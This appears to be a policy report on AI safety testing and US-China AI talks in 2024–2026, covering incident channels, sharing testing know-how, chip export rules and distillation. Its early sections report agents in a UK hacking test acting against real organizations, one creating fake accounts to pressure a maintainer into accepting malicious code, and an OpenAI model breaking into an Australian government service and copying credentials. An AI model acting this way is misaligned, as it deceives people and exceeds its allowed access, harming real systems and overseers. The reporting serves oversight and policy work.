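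A developer can report safety tests and still have an unsafe model. Later that month the American government's AI testing center, CAISI, published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, so it would be useful for other testers to repeat the result. The model also came out before the Nature paper, so its behavior cannot show whether writing the safety section changed DeepSeek's later work. To find that out, an outside tester would need to run the same tests on successive models and compare developers that adopted this kind of reporting with similar ones that did not.

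### When the test causes the accident

Teaching more people to test AI has its own risk, because testing for a dangerous ability can cause an accident, particularly if the tester removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do.

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as it often does to measure their full ability. It ran the task 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission.

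*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that most of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some involved an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it and later said it had caused no real-world harm.

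AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed. The task was very hard, and configuration mistakes sometimes led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The behavior was also rare enough for a small tester to miss. If every run had carried the same ten-in-122 risk, a tester who ran the task ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

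The other incident arose from a much more ordinary exercise in June 2026, when OpenAI's models were looking up answers to questions about Australia during internal training and evaluation. An experimental model found a way into a non-public part of a government service that publishes health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), the model ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and created new files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached medical records.

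OpenAI did not discover the first break-in until August, and it told Australian officials on September 10, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). In early October, it disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a state agency. If Australian officials had noticed the first break-in before August, OpenAI could not have told them that it was an accident.

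Shared tests can also spread a fault to everyone who uses them. Anthropic found four other incidents in its own hacking tests, all from the same outside supplier. In those tests, Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Any other institute that used those tests with the same setup could have had the same problem.

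### Can a document teach these lessons?

A short list of precautions can address much of what went wrong. In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit what an agent may do, issue passwords that soon expire, and practice shutting a test down. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. Any organization can follow this advice without knowing the details of the accidents.

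But AISI had already published software for isolating agents, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, before its own accident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and it misjudged what the agents would do. Afterward it paused its riskiest hacking tests and worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better-designed tests. It had resumed most testing by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

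This is a reason to do some of the work in person. The joint test is another, because its graders disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor, and settled many of them through discussion. A newcomer who has watched experienced staff read the logs of a failed test will probably recognize problems sooner than one who has only read a checklist.

However, AISI and OpenAI have some of the world's most experienced testers, and both still had accidents. A firm rule, such as never connecting a model with its safeguards removed to the open internet, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment in the moment, and hosts can learn it from a document. Visiting experts may be most useful for running drills in which they start a harmless but forbidden data transfer during a test and see how long the hosts take to notice.

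### Open or restricted tests

Publishing Inspect carried little risk, because the testing software itself contains no dangerous knowledge and most of the benchmarks in its ready-made tests were already public. A developer could use Inspect to score a model during training, which can help make the model more capable, but could easily write similar software instead.

Open release lets outsiders find mistakes. In the joint test, for instance, a simulated tool for searching GitHub did not support the site's usual commands, so agents could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The more people use a test, the sooner someone reports such a fault, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) adds that people have more reason to trust software they can inspect. Published material also stays available after political changes. The hacking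 half of the third joint test used code that the American government had put online, although the United States did not take part.

The main argument against publishing the tests themselves is that developers can train their models to pass them. The gap between open and closed models is wider on secret benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that this already happens. A tester can check for it by writing 200 questions and publishing a random half. If a model then answers 90% of the published questions correctly and only 60% of the secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones in training. But the secret questions become less useful with repeated testing, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model, and the developer can record them there.

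Some tests are also dangerous to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain part of the answer. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends telling the public a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material about weapons and hacking. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* similarly advises companies to publish a small sample of such a test and offer more to other developers, governments and auditors.

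That arrangement requires a list of trusted people. The network could supply one for governments, but China is not a member, so Chinese testers would have to get restricted material through government talks or private contacts. Members can test a Chinese open-weight model without showing anyone their secret questions, but only after the developer publishes the weights, unless it gives them early access.

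## The United States and China on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

China does not belong to the network of institutes that test AI models together, so its direct talks with the United States are the main official route for sharing safety know-how between the two countries with the strongest models. The talks began in 2024, and by early December 2026 they had produced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and an American plan to compare testing methods.

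### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. Afterward, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, so the meeting was better suited to stating positions than comparing technical methods. No second round took place before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that required no exchange of know-how.

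Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but there is little public record of this agreement. The White House's list of the summit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, though it is detailed enough to include the number of Boeing aircraft China would buy. The White House may have considered an agreement to talk too minor to include.

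Specialists also disagreed about the summit. A research center at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) thought it had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought it had produced almost nothing on science and technology.

By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

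### A false report about a ship

Days before the September talks, CNN reported a mistake that showed why the two governments might want a way to explain AI errors to each other. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, summarizes the September 18 report. That spring, analysts at the US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

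The Pentagon declined to comment, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry was not aware of the incident. The commentary's inference that the scare led to the alert system is based on the dates, which are weak evidence because Reuters had reported the planned talks in July, two months before CNN's story.

If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington could have used an incident channel to explain that it had acted on a false report. Beijing might not have believed the explanation, but it would have received it before deciding how to respond. An analyst prevented the boarding by taking a second look at the evidence. Either military could teach the other that kind of check without revealing anything about its models.

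Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 for trade negotiations that also covered AI. They agreed to keep talking and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

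### Two texts of one agreement

Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI.

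| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

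President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's text does not use the term, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

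The difference is probably stylistic, since American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could still matter if lawyers ever have to write rules for the channel. If the term had its usual meaning of systems far more capable than people, the channel would not cover a chatbot that misreads a cargo ship's route.

Neither passage mentions tests, security or companies. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

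### What would count as an incident

Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Huxiu's commentary, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident is serious. China wants a common definition so that Washington cannot set one alone.

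The reporting threshold determines whether the channel is usable. Huxiu's commentary cites a count by CLTR, a British research organization, of 1,664 cases of out-of-control AI by August, including 306 in July. If the two governments had reported every such case, an official would have handled about ten alerts a day in July and would soon have stopped reading them closely. If they had reported one in a hundred, the official would have handled about three that month. The commentary also cites a Stanford report's count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025. The counts cover different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two organizations also count different things, as two governments would without a shared definition.

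Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state media account, treats this as the first task for the November talks. It proposes that the two sides agree on which risks are major and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time for such details in September.

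The post also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks California could build trust with China before the federal government does. California can draw on a 2025 state law that defines "critical safety incidents" and requires large AI developers to report them. But a state cannot speak for the American military, and California would have had no authority over the episode with the ship.

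The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for the wording. Each side promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a nuclear war. This definition worked because both sides knew what a nuclear detonation was. An AI agent that copies files from a foreign ministry is harder to classify, since it may be malfunctioning or following a spy's instructions.

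A government also cannot use a channel to share a warning about something it does not know. OpenAI's model broke into an Australian service in June, but OpenAI did not discover the break-in until August. If the service had been Chinese, the United States could not have warned China before August, however good the channel between them. Faster notice would require companies to monitor their models better and to tell their own government promptly.

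The recipient may not answer, either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defense secretary to his Chinese counterpart. An AI channel run by technical staff might work better than one between ministers, because answering it would carry less political meaning.

### What happened in November

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sharing testing practices would go well beyond the September texts, which promise only an exchange of views.

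Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue also held its own session that month. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard that meeting as the promised exchange. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November and did not mention that one had taken place.

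At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xinhua also reported that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for stronger cooperation. On the same day, however, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

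Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which was the closest thing to a result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a major military operation without a person being involved.

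The three promises are different. A ship's defense system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the other two. The third would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let AI choose the targets for hours. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, with no reference to military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

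Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions testing methods, though the two sides may have compared some privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How much know-how each proposal would transfer

The proposals that both governments have accepted would transfer the least know-how.

| Proposal | Know-how transferred | Status in early December 2026 |
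|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Almost none | Both governments agreed to create a channel but have published no rules for it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None | Bessent announced an agreement; the Chinese account is more general |
| Shared criteria for serious incidents | Little | Floated in Chinese state media |
| Duties of developers before a release | Little | Floated in a Caixin opinion article |
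| Information exchange between companies | Little or much, depending on the content | Floated; absent from both governments' September texts |
| Testing methods | Moderate, or high if they include automatic graders | Bessent expected an exchange; no public sign of one |
| Security practices | Some, but of little use for building models | Floated by researchers; absent from both September texts |

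Even an incident notice can carry useful information. A state that receives the warning "One of our models has escaped its test environment and may be attacking your hospitals" knows what to look for. If the sender adds how the model got out, the recipient can check its own test environments, but it also learns something about the sender's defenses. The sender can withhold such details until it has repaired the fault.

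In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A rule that every developer must test for hacking ability would specify what a Chinese company has to test, but not how. That makes the rule easy to share, but a company with inexperienced testers could follow it and still miss the danger.

Bessent's phrase "best practices" covers many kinds of know-how. Advice to attempt each hacking task five times would improve a Chinese company's tests without improving its models. A set of automatically graded hacking tasks could also be used to train the models. American negotiators could share the advice and withhold the tasks, but only if someone in the delegation understands the difference. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade cannot settle such details, and delegations without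 testers will not pass on tacit knowledge.

### Who wants to share, and why

RAND favors sharing procedures but avoiding technical cooperation, because such cooperation might shorten the American lead. The record of nuclear security aid to Pakistan supports this approach, since fences and training revealed little about warheads. But China has the least to learn about the subjects that are safest to share. Chinese researchers already have a risk framework much like the Western ones, so another document would add little. Brookings favors sharing testing methods as well.

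According to Chow, some former American officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this view, the United States can gain even if the two sides never agree. The dangers that Chinese officials raise, and the subjects they refuse to discuss, suggest what they are worried about and what they may be building. American visitors to China's nuclear sites in the 1990s learned a good deal in this way.

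China also learns from these talks, and a delegation that says more gives away more. A government that thinks the other side has come to collect intelligence will send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers. So the more openly Washington treats the talks as a source of intelligence, the less it will hear that is useful for safety.

The case against sharing has supporters inside the administration conducting the talks. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Their argument is strongest where misuse is the main danger. If people in China use a model for cyberattacks, help that makes the model follow instructions more reliably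 also helps the attackers. A lead may also give American companies time to fix weaknesses before a rival's model can find them.

But a lead in AI does not protect Americans from a Chinese company's accident. If an AI agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and attacks a bank in Chicago, a stronger model in San Francisco does little to help the bank. The argument also applies poorly to incident notices, which do not improve anyone's model. Bessent seems to accept this, since he said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

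Many commentators in China doubt Washington's motives. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did with the November chip rules described below. Their best argument is that a government cannot easily present itself as a partner in safety while trying to slow the other side's whole industry. A definition of "serious incident" written in Washington could also become a reason to restrict Chinese models.

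A reciprocal channel would partly address this. American models caused the best-known incidents of 2026, in the British hacking test and on the Australian government's systems, so under fair rules the United States would often have to report first. If the United States did ask for talks because it feared falling behind, China would have more leverage over the terms. Xi's calls for coordination suggest that the leadership sees some benefit in it despite the suspicion in the state media.

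Yuyuan Tantian also argues in its post that AI governance should include more countries and let China take part fully. The United States has some reason to resist, because a larger group would take longer to agree. But agents that break into computers also attack people in other countries, such as Brazil, and a channel between the US and Chinese governments does not warn those countries.

### New chip rules on the day of the summit

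Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers abroad, which let them use American chips without importing them. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on the day of the meeting.

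The United States has kept chip export controls separate from the safety talks. According to Huxiu's commentary, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda in September. There is a precedent for this separation, since American officials publicized their warhead locks to Moscow during an arms race. A government can want its rival to advance slowly and also want it to avoid accidents, without contradiction.

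The two policies still affect each other. The Chinese developer Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. If each new model came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot would fall about three months further behind on average.

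That could help safety by giving Moonshot more time to test each model. It could also hurt safety, because tests use computing power too, and a company short of chips may cut testing before training. The effect will depend partly on what the Chinese government requires, and there is no evidence yet from the new rule.

The rule may also make Chinese training harder to observe. The owner of a data center in Malaysia can see roughly how much computing a customer uses, and a foreign government can ask the owner about it. If the customer moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data center, outsiders lose that information. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy with a license, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, so the controls could slow its developers for some time.

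Chips would also be the obvious thing to offer in exchange for safety commitments, in a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager modeled. By leaving chips out, Washington avoids weakening its controls but gives up its strongest offer, so it can get only the measures China would accept without getting anything in return. For now those may include an incident channel, which serves both sides, but they are unlikely to include inspections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expects the chip rules to test the improvement in relations.

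### Distillation and the companies

In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. On September 8, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this, according to Huxiu's commentary. China responded to the accusation but still took part in the talks.

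The dispute harms exchanges between companies more than those between governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already work together against distillation, and they are unlikely to send their best testers to a company they suspect of copying their products. Chinese developers may fear that an American offer to review their models is a way to look for evidence of copying.

The risk of distillation also affects which test results are safe to share. Suppose an American developer runs a strong model 100 times on each of 200 programming tasks. Sharing the pass rate for each task would give a Chinese company 200 numbers to compare with its own model's results. Sharing the full records would give it 20,000 examples of a stronger model working through a problem, which is the material that distillation needs. Researchers often want the full records to see why a model failed. The developer could share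 only the records of failed attempts, or only those of an older model that the recipient has already matched.

There is also a safety argument for helping companies that distill rivals' models. A model trained on a rival model's answers to programming questions may learn to program without learning to refuse dangerous requests, as the rival's model was trained to do. Its maker would then have a more capable model than its own research would have produced, and perhaps little experience testing models that strong. American developers have good commercial reasons not to reward such a company, but they could still give it examples of requests to refuse.
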